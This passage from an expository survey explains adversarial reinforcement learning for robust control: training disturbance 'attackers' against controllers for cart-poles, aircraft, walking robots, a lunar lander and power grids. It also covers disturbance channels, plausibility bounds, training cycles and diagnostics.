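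Adversarial training may also need more rounds. Marquis and colleagues trained four aircraft controllers for each combination of method and training length, then tested them against an attacker that had trained on a different controller. After 100 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers strayed from the path by 5.83 metres on average, compared with 4.76 metres for controllers trained with random disturbances. After 500 rounds, the adversarially trained controllers did better, averaging 4.21 metres compared with 4.94. Marquis and colleagues think the 100-round controllers had probably not converged. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only four controllers, but a designer who stopped at 100 rounds would have concluded that adversarial training worked less well than random disturbances.

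*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) identifies attacker training as a possible bottleneck in alternating training and uses a more efficient method for it, so that the whole loop needs fewer steps.

### Learning at every step from stored data

Lee and Lee update both agents throughout each run instead of alternating between them. After every simulated step, their program saves the state, both actions, the cost and the next state in a shared store called a replay buffer. It then draws 128 saved steps at random and updates the agents from them. The buffer can hold a million steps and training lasts 100,000, so the program never deletes anything and uses each step about 128 times on average.

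Old data remain usable because each stored step includes the attacker's action. A network called a critic learns $Q(s,a,w)$, the total future cost if the defender plays $a$ and the attacker plays $w$ in state $s$. The simulator's response to a given $a$ and $w$ doesn't depend on which version of each agent chose them, so the critic can still learn from steps recorded early in training. For the costs after that step, the program uses the critic's own estimate for slowly updated copies of the two current policies. The defender then adjusts its action to lower $Q$, while the attacker adjusts its own to raise $Q$ minus a penalty for disturbance energy.

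Learning from stored data in this way requires a critic that takes both agents' actions as input. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses stored data, but it keeps a separate store for each agent and gives each agent's critic only that agent's action. A stored next state then reflects the disturbance from whichever attacker was active at the time, and the defender's critic cannot correct for it. The longer the data is kept, the more the defender learns about attackers that have since changed.

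For comparison, Lee and Lee also trained a version of RARL in which the agents take turns in blocks of ten runs. On the single pendulum, where every run has 100 steps, each agent gets about fifty turns. The comparison can't show which schedule is better, because the two methods also reward the attacker differently.

### Gradients through the simulator

REINFORCE and PPO find out which actions help by trying them. If the designer knows the equations of motion and can differentiate them, the program can calculate this instead. On the one-dimensional cart, the defender plays $u = -kx$, so the next position is

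$$x_1 = (1-k)\,x_0 + w_0, \qquad \frac{d(x_1^2)}{dk} = -2x_0x_1.$$

With $x_0 = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $w_0 = 0.2$, the cart moves to 0.7, and the derivative of the squared distance with respect to $k$ is −1.4. The defender should therefore raise $k$, and an increase of 0.01 would reduce the squared distance by about 0.014. The same run gives a derivative with respect to $w_0$ of $2x_1 = 1.4$, so the attacker should push harder to the right.

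Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this for whole runs. (A cyber-physical system is a machine controlled by software.) On their cart-pole, the defender sets the force on the cart, while the attacker sets the friction of the track and moves a target the cart has to follow. A run lasts 40 steps, or two seconds. The program scores how safely the run stays within limits on the pole's angle and the distance to the target, then works backwards through all 40 steps with the chain rule to find how each network weight affected the score. It then changes the attacker's weights to lower the score and the defender's to raise it.

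Bortolussi and colleagues update the attacker once and then the defender twice in each round. They report that the number of updates for each side strongly affects the result, and they tuned these numbers by hand until the attacker produced difficult conditions without preventing the defender from learning. If every update uses a single run, as in their pseudocode, a round takes 120 simulated steps, and all 500 rounds take 60,000. One round of the RARL schedule assumed above takes 100,000 steps.

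The saving depends on having equations that a program can differentiate. Abrupt changes in motion, such as a foot striking the ground or a wheel beginning to slip, are difficult because the derivative can be misleading or undefined at the moment of change. The trained defender also switched its force rapidly back and forth, the same kind of behaviour that broke Xu and Tran's cart. Bortolussi and colleagues propose penalising the control signal to prevent this switching.

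### Adding the attacker last

RARL starts with two random policies, which can waste the attacker's first rounds. An untrained defender drops the pole almost immediately whatever the attacker does, so the attacker learns little about which pushes are harmful.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026) add the attacker only in the last of three training stages. The defender first learns to land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon from random starting conditions without disturbances. It then trains with random disturbances of increasing strength. Finally, it takes turns learning with an attacker that controls an outside force, the misalignment of the engine's thrust and a loss of fuel efficiency. The attacker's disturbances have the same limits as the random ones in the second stage, and it can change each one only gradually.

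The defender could already handle random disturbances within those limits, so the start of the last stage also tested how far its random training carried over to an attacker. The attacker found sequences within the same limits that made the landings much less accurate, because random training had not prepared the defender for disturbances that build up in a coordinated way. After the last stage, the defender coped better with strong disturbances but lost some precision under mild ones. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their lander is a point mass that cannot rotate.

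Their game is also not quite zero-sum in practice. The defender receives rewards for steady progress and penalties for thrust, while the attacker's reward is the final distance from the landing pad. The attacker therefore has no incentive to look for attacks that waste fuel without moving the landing point, even though these would lower the defender's reward.

Training in stages requires choosing how quickly to increase the disturbance. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) trains robot policies on recorded data, then continues training them under disturbances. Steadily raising the probability of a disturbance made the policies perform worse in undisturbed conditions, but adjusting the probability to the policy's current performance reduced this loss.

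### What each side observes

The attacker can time its disturbances only by what it observes. In RARL, both agents see the full state at every step, but neither sees the action the other is about to take. On the cart-pole, Pinto and colleagues' attacker learned to push a leaning pole further over. When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up even more to stay under it and might run off the track. That push depends on the cart's velocity, so an attacker that saw only the pole could not have chosen it.

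Marquis and colleagues give the two agents different information. The attacker alters six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces on the aircraft. It receives the aircraft's deviations from its planned motion and the current size of each alteration. The defender receives the same deviations, its last command, the planned path and how close its controls are to their limits. It doesn't receive the alterations, so it can respond only to their effects. In one example flight, the attacker mostly kept the alterations at their limits, but oscillated some of them when the aircraft came out of a turn. Marquis and colleagues suggest that it was exploiting a moment when controllers are more vulnerable.

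The lunar lander's defender observes the disturbances, including the exact angle of the misaligned thrust. It can correct for a constant angle by aiming the engine differently, so the attacker probably gains more from disturbances that keep changing. The attacker's network has a memory of earlier steps, which helps it produce such sequences. But a real lander would have to estimate the misalignment from its own motion, and training a defender that is given the exact angle cannot reveal failures caused by a late estimate.

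If the attacker falsifies the sensor readings, the defender no longer knows the true state, which makes its problem harder even when the attacker's policy is fixed. In a grid example from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, an agent's policy is optimal when its readings are correct, but an attacker that shifts the agent's observed position by one square can make it walk into a trap repeatedly. Past observations and actions can help the defender detect the false readings, and in their experiments on simulated robots, a defender with memory was more robust.

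Bortolussi and colleagues add random numbers to what their attacker observes, so it can produce different disturbances in the same state. The defender then trains on a wider variety of disturbances.

### Cycles and stalls

The lander's training curves swing back and forth as the attacker finds a weakness and the defender then learns to counter it. Such swings may die out, but they can also go on forever, as a game with one number per player shows. Let $\theta$ be the defender's push and $\phi$ the attacker's, with positive numbers meaning right. The defender's cost is $\theta\phi$, which is high when both push the same way. At the equilibrium both numbers are zero. In each round the players adjust their pushes by

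$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\phi, \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\theta,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If they take turns, the attacker uses the defender's new $\theta$, and if they move simultaneously it uses the old one. With $\eta = 1$ and a start at $\theta = 1$, $\phi = 0$, they move as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn: $\theta$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
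| In turn: $\phi$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Simultaneously: $\theta$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Simultaneously: $\phi$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −8 |

The players who take turns return to their starting point after six rounds, while those who move simultaneously spiral outwards. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that in this game simultaneous updates diverge, while alternating updates stay bounded without converging. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends the contrast to games in which each player controls many numbers, where alternating updates stay bounded as long as the step size is small enough.

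When the players take turns, their pushes average to the equilibrium, zero, over a full cycle. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) proves more generally that the average over $T$ alternating updates approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ if the equilibrium lies in the interior of the allowed range. But RARL returns the last defender, not an average, and that defender could come from any point in the cycle. The proofs also cover only games in which the cost is linear in each player's numbers, and a neural network's cost isn't linear in its weights. They therefore suggest that RARL may cycle but can't be used to predict when it will.

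Longer phases do not necessarily help. If the pushes must stay between −1 and 1, and each player reaches its best reply before the other responds, both jump from one end of the range to the other forever.

Training can also stall without cycling. Wu and colleagues found that an attacker can repeatedly drive a simulated walking robot into states from which it cannot recover, with its torso low and its speed near zero. The defender's data then contain mostly failures and little good walking. On the cart-pole, if every run ends after about 15 steps whatever the defender does, all its actions have similar returns and the updates give it little improvement. An attacker that is too weak has the same problem, because every run reaches 500 steps whichever pushes it chooses.

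### What to log

A rising return against the current attacker can mean either that the defender has improved or that the attacker has got worse. Wu and colleagues therefore remove the attacker every five rounds and measure the defender's average return over a range of masses, friction values and similar properties. After 200 rounds of training, they freeze the defender and continue to train the attacker against it to test whether the defender can withstand attacks it has not already met. Running this test during training as well would reveal problems earlier but require many more simulated steps.

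Testing the defender against saved copies of earlier attackers can reveal a cycle. In the table above, the defender that takes turns has $\theta = -1$ in round 3, so its cost is −1 against the attacker from round 2 and +1 against the attacker from round 4. If a defender keeps improving against the current attacker but gets worse against saved ones, it is probably cycling.

A designer can detect a stall by recording how long runs last and how much returns vary within a batch. Very short runs with almost identical returns suggest that the attacker is overwhelming the defender, while full-length runs with identical returns suggest that the attacker has no effect.

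Many methods with critics, including that of Wu and colleagues, train two critics for each agent and use the lower estimate to avoid excessive optimism. Under an attacker, the estimates can drift far apart. This is another warning sign, because the lower one then becomes much too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues record the average difference between the two estimates. Their method had steadier critics and higher robustness scores than the method they built on, but it also changed the attacker's objective, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the critics.

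## What the attacker can change and how it finds harmful disturbances

An attacker can reveal only the failures that its disturbances can cause. In RARL, it applies forces at points the designer picks in advance. Other methods let it alter the defender's commands or sensor readings, or the machine's physical parameters. Each type of disturbance covers different faults and human actions.

### Forces on the body

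Pinto and colleagues choose the points of attack separately for each simulated robot. The attacker pushes the centre of the pole on the cart-pole, the foot of a one-legged hopper, and both feet of a two-legged walker. Where a force is applied determines which real disturbances it can represent. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train attackers to make four-legged robots fall. Forces on the robot's trunk imitate pushes and payloads, and forces on its feet imitate stumbling and slipping. A person who shoves the robot or kicks its leg away also applies forces of this kind.

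The direction of the attacker's force also limits what it can imitate. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, the forces are horizontal, so they can imitate a heavy load's inertia, which resists changes in speed, but not its weight, which presses the robot down. An attacker's force can also do more than the fault it represents. Friction always opposes motion, but the attacker can also push a robot the way it is already moving, so the defender prepares for something harsher than friction.

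The defender cannot practice handling a faulty sensor if the attacker only applies forces. A force may produce the same motion that a false reading would have caused, but the defender's readings stay correct, so the defender never learns to distrust them.

### Changed commands

An attacker on the command channel alters what the defender tells the motors to do. In nature this represents a weak or slow motor, and among human acts it represents false commands like the ones Boden sent at Maroochy. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, give two formulas for it. Let $a$ be the defender's action, $w$ the attacker's, and $u$ the action that the machine executes. In the first formula the attacker sometimes takes over completely:

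$$u = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha, \\ w & \text{with probability } \alpha. \end{cases}$$

In the second, the machine always executes a mixture:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha w.$$

Tessler and colleagues associate replacement with abrupt events such as a sudden push, and the mixture with a constant force or a changed mass. On Xu and Tran's cart, whose motor accepts −10 to +10 volts, a replacement attacker with $\alpha = 0.1$ takes over at one step in ten on average and can apply the full voltage in reverse. Nine times out of ten it loses control at the next step, a hundredth of a second later. A mixing attacker with the same $\alpha$ acts at every step, but weakly. If the defender chooses 0 volts, the attacker can apply at most 1 volt in either direction. If the defender chooses +10 and the attacker −10, the motor receives +8.

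The two formulas can also call for different kinds of defender. In a one-step game with actions between −1 and 1, $\alpha = 1/2$ and a reward of $u^2$, the defender wants $u$ to be far from zero in either direction. Under the mixture, a defender that always plays the same $a$ gets zero reward, because the attacker can cancel it with $w = -a$. If the defender instead picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the attacker cannot cancel both, and the average reward is $(1+w^2)/4$, which is at least 1/4. Under replacement, the two actions are never added together, so the attacker cannot cancel the defender's action, and a defender that always plays 1 gets at least 1/2 on average. Tessler and colleagues prove that, in general, some best policy under replacement is deterministic, while under the mixture the defender may need to randomise. They trained deterministic policies for both, so their mixture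 defenders may fall short of the best possible.

Tessler and colleagues tuned both methods on the simulated hopper, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.2, and tested the trained agents without an attacker on body masses not used in training. Replacement worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while the mixture showed no clear relation between $\alpha$ and performance. In most other tasks, both methods beat ordinary training even without a disturbance, so part of the gain may have little to do with withstanding attacks. Replacement also beat ordinary training when they removed the random noise that normally makes an agent try new actions, because the attacker's interventions supplied enough variety. On the pole-balancing task, replacement did worse than ordinary training. They suspect that the settings tuned on the hopper did not suit this task or that the attacker was too strong for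 it.

An attacker that alters the motor commands can move the machine only as its own motors could. In $Ax + Bu + Cw$, this means $C = B$. The cart's motor drives the cart, so a false command cannot push the pole from the side while the cart stands still. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in having the designer set a single number instead of a list of possible models, but they acknowledge that the method cannot handle every kind of worst case.

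### An optimal attacker inside the critic

Training a separate attacker takes extra runs in the simulator. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, avoid this by computing the attack from a critic. The machine executes $a + \delta$, where no component of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$. For a policy without randomness, the critic learns

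$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} Q(s',\, a' + \delta)\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the defender's action there. An ordinary critic has the same equation without the minimum. With it, $Q$ estimates the return if an attacker picks the worst $\delta$ at every later step. The program searches for that $\delta$ by 15 to 20 small moves along the gradient of $Q$. The defender then learns from a weighted combination of this critic and an ordinary estimate of its undisturbed performance. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact version of the method converges to the best policy against the strongest attacker, although with neural networks both the critic and the search are approximate.

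The tests used simulated robots whose commands run from −1 to 1. The average returns for Ant, a four-legged robot, with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ were as follows.

| Disturbance of the commands | Trained with ordinary PPO | Trained with the new critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,964 | 3,135 |
| Random size and sign at each step | 2,429 | 2,588 |
| Full size, random signs at each step | 1,876 | 1,961 |
| Worst choice if no further attack follows | 540 | 890 |
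| Worst choice if the attack continues | −114 | 523 |

The standard errors are about 140 to 250, so only the last row shows a fairly clear difference between the two policies. The gain was larger on the hopper, where the return under the strongest attack rose from 1,473 to 2,575. Nie and colleagues also built their method on TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored data. With that version, a simulated running robot's return under the strongest attack rose only from 2,941 to 3,228, with standard errors above 400. The strongest attack also comes from the same kind of critic used in training, which may favour the new method.

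Nie and colleagues also ran the two methods from Tessler and colleagues, and got much worse results than the original paper reported. On the undisturbed Ant, the better of the two reached a return of 705, against 5,548 for ordinary TD3. On the hopper, which Tessler and colleagues had used to tune their settings, the better one reached 2,865 against 3,155. These methods may need to be retuned for each robot.

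Searching for $\delta$ lengthens training. For the same number of steps on a two-legged walker, it raised training time from 1.60 to 3.05 hours with PPO and from 1.87 to 5.41 hours with TD3. Nie and colleagues also note as a limitation that they hold $\varepsilon$ constant throughout a run, while the strength of real disturbances may vary.

### False sensor readings

Sensors drift, pick up noise and come loose, and people can falsify their readings. A false reading affects the machine only through the defender's commands, so the attacker's power depends on the defender's policy. The attacker can do little if the policy gives almost the same command for every reading within the bound, but if the command changes abruptly somewhere in that range, a tiny error can reverse the motor.

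Training against forces can make this weakness worse, as the cart in one dimension shows. The defender now reads $x + \delta$ instead of $x$, so it plays $u = -k(x+\delta)$ and the next position is

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t - k\,\delta_t.$$

If the sensor error alternates between $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, the cart eventually swings by $k\delta/(2-k)$ on either side of its mark. The swing is $0.45\,\delta$ for the defender trained without an attacker, which has $k = 0.618$, and $\delta$ for the defender trained against the harshest force attacker, which has $k = 1$. Because the defender that reacts most strongly to real pushes is also the most sensitive to sensor errors, a designer who trains only against forces should test the effect of sensor errors separately.

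In a real robot, sensor errors and motor errors occur together. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets one attacker alter both the sensor readings and the motor commands of a simulated humanoid. These alterations are meant to represent sensor noise, slow actuators and mechanical wear.

A defender usually also receives outside instructions, such as the speed and direction in which an operator wants a robot to walk. Shi and colleagues treat these instructions as a separate channel the attacker can change, to represent a careless or malicious operator or a faulty navigation program.

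### Physical parameters and the starting scene

Because the attacker exists only in a simulator, designers can give it what Pinto and colleagues call "super-powers", such as the ability to suddenly change the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. Changes to parameters like these can represent ice, wear or a leaking fuel tank, as well as human actions such as overloading a vehicle or fitting a part wrongly. Changing a parameter affects the simulated motion only through the terms of the equations that contain it. For example, higher friction slows a moving cart but cannot set a stationary one in motion, and no values of the thirteen parameters in Xu and Tran's model make its wheel slip.

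The attacker should also change each parameter at a realistic rate. A bearing wears over months, so an attacker that represents wear should choose the friction once, at the start of the run, rather than reset it a hundred times a second. Faster changes make sense if the attacker represents a floor with patches of ice.

Some disturbances happen entirely before the defender starts acting. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) let the attacker rearrange a simulated kitchen where an agent cooks onion soup. The attacker can put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot, and the size of the disturbance is the number of such changes. Wang and Liu allow only arrangements that could arise in the kitchen itself, such as a dish someone misplaced by accident, so the attacker cannot put a dish inside a wall.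 The attack substantially lowered the agents' rewards, although in most cases the agents could still have carried out their usual movements.

### Bounds that keep disturbances plausible

An attacker without limits finds failures that tell the designer nothing. Shi and colleagues give the example of a force of 10,000 newtons on a robot that weighs 50 kilograms. Designers use three kinds of limit on a disturbance $w_t$:

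$$|w_t| \le \varepsilon, \qquad |w_t - w_{t-1}| \le d, \qquad \sum_t w_t^2 \le E.$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ on the size of a disturbance rules out absurdly large forces. Its value should be based on measurements where possible. Shi and colleagues let the adversary falsify orientation readings by up to 3 degrees, because motion capture showed that the robot's own estimate was off by almost 3 degrees at worst on a flat indoor floor.

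Attackers limited only in the size of their disturbances tend to jump between the two extremes, whereas real estimation errors drift. Shi and colleagues therefore let each disturbance to their most robust controller change by no more than a tenth of its maximum per step of 0.02 seconds. The attacker then needs 0.4 seconds to swing a disturbance from one extreme to the other, so a full-size oscillation takes at least 0.8 seconds. The disturbance can still oscillate five times a second, but only at a quarter of its maximum size. They also penalise large weights in the attacker's network, which makes it respond to similar states with similar disturbances.

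The limit $E$ on total energy forces the attacker to choose when to push hard. In a run of 500 steps with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $E = 50$, it can push at full strength for 50 steps or at about a third of full strength throughout. A gust of wind that dies down has a limit of this kind. Zhang, Cao and colleagues instead limit the number of steps on which the attacker acts, by giving it a fixed penalty for each one. They argue that an attacker that is always active wastes effort while the robot is stable, and that it makes the defender overly cautious instead of fixing its weaknesses.

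If the attacker changes several commands at once, the bound also has to specify how the changes add up. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) attack the two engine commands of a simulated lunar lander, each of which runs from −1 to 1. One version limits the sum of the two changes to 1. The other limits the square root of the sum of their squares to 1, which lets the attacker change both commands by 0.71 at once. Under the first, tighter limit, attacks reduced the average score of ordinary agents from 2.21 to 0.74, which is in the range where the lander crashes or flies away. Adversarially trained agents scored 2.39 under attack and 2.21 without it. Agents trained under the looser limit scored only 1.74 without an attack.

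None of these bounds guarantees that a disturbance is realistic, and a limit on change per step excludes some realistic ones, such as collisions, which reach full force almost at once. Within all three bounds, an attacker can still reverse a breeze each time the robot lifts a foot. Weather doesn't do this, but a person with a fan could, so the sequence may be implausible as wind but quite plausible as sabotage.

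### Search against random sampling

To avoid training an attacker, a designer could draw disturbances at random within the same bounds. If an independent coin flip sets the direction of each push, a steady push almost never occurs. The chance that 50 in a row go to the same side is $2^{-49}$, or about one in 560 trillion. A program that draws one push at the start of each run and holds it produces a steady push every time.

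The disturbances that random sampling misses therefore depend on how the samples are drawn. A program that keeps the previous direction with probability 0.98 at each step, and otherwise reverses it, will push to one side throughout in 37 percent of runs. But suppose a robot sways with a period of 20 steps, and the harmful pattern reverses every ten. The program will produce the four reversals at exactly the right steps in only about one in 15 million runs. A designer who knows about the swaying can sample oscillating pushes instead, but otherwise needs a search to find the harmful pattern.

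A learned attacker can also react to what the machine is doing. For example, it might push a pole further in whichever direction the pole is leaning, so the sequence of pushes differs in every run. A sampler that fixes its sequence in advance could produce those pushes only by chance.

In Nie and colleagues' tests on Ant, the ordinary policy had a return of 1,876 under disturbances with random signs and the largest size the bound allowed, but −114 under a planned attack within the same bound. The timing and direction of the disturbances therefore account for the whole difference. When the attacker chose each disturbance as if it were the last, the return was 540, so planning ahead also made the attack more harmful.

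Shi and colleagues compared a learned attacker with four common tests on a simple walking controller. The tests applied a random constant push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-force pushes in random directions on the same schedule, and random impacts lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned attacker, with the same force limit, made it fall every time. The first test would have found the most damaging disturbance for the one-dimensional cart, which was a constant push. A walking robot, however, is vulnerable at particular moments in its stride, so the attacker has to vary its push.

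A learned attacker can show that a failure exists but not how often it will occur. Random tests can estimate that frequency. If none of 1,000 runs ends in a fall, the probability of a fall under that kind of random push is very likely below 0.3 percent. Fixed tests also make robots easier to compare. *ADP* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk, tests them with sudden pushes from four directions that change the robot's velocity by 1.5 to 4.5 metres per second, in steps of 0.5. Another laboratory can repeat these 28 tests exactly, which is harder with an attacker that has adapted to one policy.

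### Hidden weaknesses in a lunar lander

The lander of Leiva-Vélez and colleagues, which trained first without disturbances, then with random ones and finally against an attacker, combines three of the channels. Its velocity $v$ and mass $m$ change according to

$$\dot{v} = g + \frac{T + d_{\text{int}}}{m} + d_{\text{ext}}, \qquad \dot{m} = -\frac{\|T\|}{I_{\text{sp}}\, g_0}.$$

Here $g$ is the Moon's gravity, $T$ is the thrust that the defender commands, and $g_0$ is a constant. The term $d_{\text{ext}}$ represents the outside force, and $d_{\text{int}}$ represents the thrust misalignment. The loss of fuel efficiency lowers $I_{\text{sp}}$, which affects the motion only gradually, as the lander burns more fuel and becomes lighter than it should be.

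The attacker found harmful sequences of disturbances within the bounds used for random training, even though the defender observed the current value of every disturbance. The defender's failures therefore cannot have come from not knowing the current disturbance.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues then compared the policies from the three stages under disturbances of increasing size, both within the training range and beyond it. They varied each channel separately and all of them together, drew the directions of the disturbances at random at the start of each run, and ran each setting 100 times. The policy trained without disturbances lost precision as soon as any disturbance appeared, and random training helped under most conditions. The adversarially trained policy lost precision under mild disturbances, and they think this was because it had partly specialised in the attacker's disturbances.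 They propose mixing undisturbed, random and adversarial runs throughout training.

The attacker's reward is only the lander's final distance from the pad, not the negative of the defender's reward, so the attacker leaves some failures unexplored. A soft landing also requires a low speed at touchdown. An attack that made the lander hit the centre of the pad at high speed would earn no reward, so training does not steer the attacker towards such attacks.

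### Making walking robots fall

Shi and colleagues had the opposite problem, because an exactly zero-sum reward led their attacker away from the failures they wanted to find. A walking controller earns its reward for following the requested speed, lifting its feet and not straining its motors. When they gave the attacker the negative of this reward, it learned to make the robot walk at the wrong speed and with high torques, but not to make it fall. A fall ends the run with a reward of zero, whereas bad walking can give the defender a negative reward, which is better for the attacker. They therefore penalized the attacker for every step on which the robot was still up, and added small bonuses for tilting or shaking the robot and for overloading its motors. Changing the weights of these terms produced attackers that caused different failures, such as a front leg hitting the body or a knee motor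 exceeding its limit.

The main target was the controller that a four-legged robot, ANYmal, used when it helped its team win a contest held in caves and tunnels by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The attacker could change the requested speed by up to 0.5 metres per second (and 0.5 radians per second in turning), add orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet, about the weight of one and a half litres of water. It could make the robot fall by using any two of these channels but not by using only one, so testing each channel separately would have missed the weakness.

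Forces like these are hard to reproduce on a real robot, so Shi and colleagues used false instructions and orientation errors instead. On flat ground, both the simulated and the real robot lost their balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed upright with errors of up to 2 degrees. On simulated stairs, the attacker first turned the robot into a bad position at the edge, then made it fall.

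People find such weaknesses less easily than learned attackers do. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller with joysticks for five minutes each. Three made the robot fall, the fastest in an average of 4.0 seconds. A learned attacker needed 1.38 seconds, despite being limited to five changes a second and having no access to the joint sensors. An expert with a week might do far better, but most volunteers failed even though this controller had received no training against random pushes.

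To repair the contest controller, Shi and colleagues trained it further, with a 5 percent chance of facing the attacker instead of random disturbances. Newly trained attackers then failed to make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and its ordinary walking hardly changed. They stress that their search is not guaranteed to find every weakness, because each attacker tends to settle on a single strategy.

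Training against an attacker can leave a controller vulnerable to pushes that the attacker could not make, as an experiment with the simple controller shows. Shi and colleagues first allowed the attacker to push the robot forwards, backwards and to one side, but not to the other. After this attacker made the robot fall, they trained the controller against it. They then trained a new attacker that could push to both sides. It made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction unavailable to the first attacker.

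## Attackers and defenders on power grids

Weather, accidents and intruders can all push the voltage on a power grid too high or too low. Engineers state voltage as a fraction of its intended value, so 1.1 is 10 percent above it. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard for distribution grids that allows 0.9 to 1.1, with dips to 0.85 for at most 5 percent of a week. When the voltage goes too far out of range, equipment disconnects, which can cause trouble elsewhere. The University of Oldenburg's *Putting smart agents through their paces* recounts how a chain reaction of such disconnections blacked out Spain and Portugal within seconds on 28 April 2025.

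The voltage at the far end of a power line may rise because a solar farm is feeding in more power than usual, because something has broken, or because an intruder has changed the settings of some equipment. Veith, Balduin and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge*, consider such causes hard to distinguish and note that the operator has to counter the rise in any case. They add that if the operator pays for help with the voltage through a local market, participants could create a problem and then earn money by solving it, possibly without breaking any rule. They therefore let the attacker stand for anything that might harm the system, and the defender learns to restore the voltage without diagnosing why it changed.

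### Agents that differ only in their reward

In Adversarial Resilience Learning (ARL), a method from Fischer and colleagues, an attacker and a defender act on the same simulated grid. As in RARL, neither observes what the other does, and the designer decides which controls the attacker has. ARL also withholds the meaning of the sensors and controls from the agents. An agent might read a number between 0.85 and 1.15 without knowing that it is a voltage, or choose among five numbered options without knowing that they are the positions of a tap changer, a device that adjusts a transformer's voltage. The agents have to learn by trial and error what each control does.

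Only the reward makes an agent an attacker. Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost (2020), in *The Adversarial Resilience Learning Architecture for AI-based Modelling, Exploration, and Operation*, use

$$r_{\text{defender}} = e^{-(\bar v-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} - c, \qquad r_{\text{attacker}} = -e^{-(\bar v-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} - c.$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of the voltages the agent reads, $\mu$ is the target, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward changes as $\bar v$ moves away from the target, and $c$ is a constant. If both agents read the same sensors at the same moment, their rewards add up to $-2c$, so the game is in effect zero-sum.

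The average sensor reading can hide serious problems. If half the sensors read 0.86 and the other half 1.14, the average is exactly 1.0, although every reading is close to this grid's limits of 0.85 and 1.15. With $\mu = 1$, the defender then gets its highest reward and the attacker its lowest. The attacker therefore has no incentive to look for such states, and the defender gets little practice with them.

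The timing of the reward calculation also matters, as an early trial by Fischer and colleagues shows. On a small simulated grid with four generators and six loads, the attacker set the tap changers while the defender set the generators and loads. Late in the run, voltages climbed past 1.05 and the defender could not bring the average back to an acceptable level. Yet both agents received positive rewards about equally often. The agents took turns, and each received its reward right after its own move, so the defender was rewarded for improvements that the attacker then undid. Fischer and colleagues found no conclusive reason for the defender's loss.

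### The coin experiment

Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost tested ARL as a game on a larger grid modelled on a city. The grid has 40 points of consumption, of which 18 represent whole districts and 22 represent large industrial consumers. Two conventional power plants, five wind farms and 18 groups of solar installations have a nominal output of 51 megawatts. Four of the 22 transformers link the city to the high-voltage grid, and the other 18 supply the districts.

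The attacker can change the output of every generator and the consumption of every load. The defender has the same controls and can also adjust the transformers. Veith and colleagues let both agents control the same equipment because a real virus or botnet might override an operator's commands without locking the operator out. After each action, the program calculates the power flows and disconnects any equipment that violates the technical rules.

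The defender starts with 10,000 coins and loses some for each outage. A transformer costs 20 coins and a power line 10. A generator or load costs

$$0.1\,P_N\,\frac{t}{T},$$

where $P_N$ is its nominal power, $t$ the number of steps it spends offline, and $T$ the length of the simulation. Veith and colleagues don't state the unit of $P_N$, but kilowatts would fit the 10,000 coins. A wind farm of 2 megawatts that is offline for half the run would then cost 100 coins, and all the generators together at most 5,100. Since all 22 transformers are worth only 440 coins, an attacker could hardly win everything without also cutting off much of the city's consumption. One failure can cost the defender several times over, because a lost transformer takes its customers offline too.

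The coins measure success in the game, but during play the agents measure their performance by the average voltage, so an attacker can get better at moving the average without winning more coins.

ARL's software can run different learning algorithms against each other, from simple Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action, to methods with many parallel workers. The experiment was partly meant to verify this. But Veith and colleagues don't name the algorithms they ran, and they report only averages over all runs, so readers can't tell which algorithm attacks or defends better. They left that comparison, for example between an improved form of Q-learning and a method with a critic, to later work.

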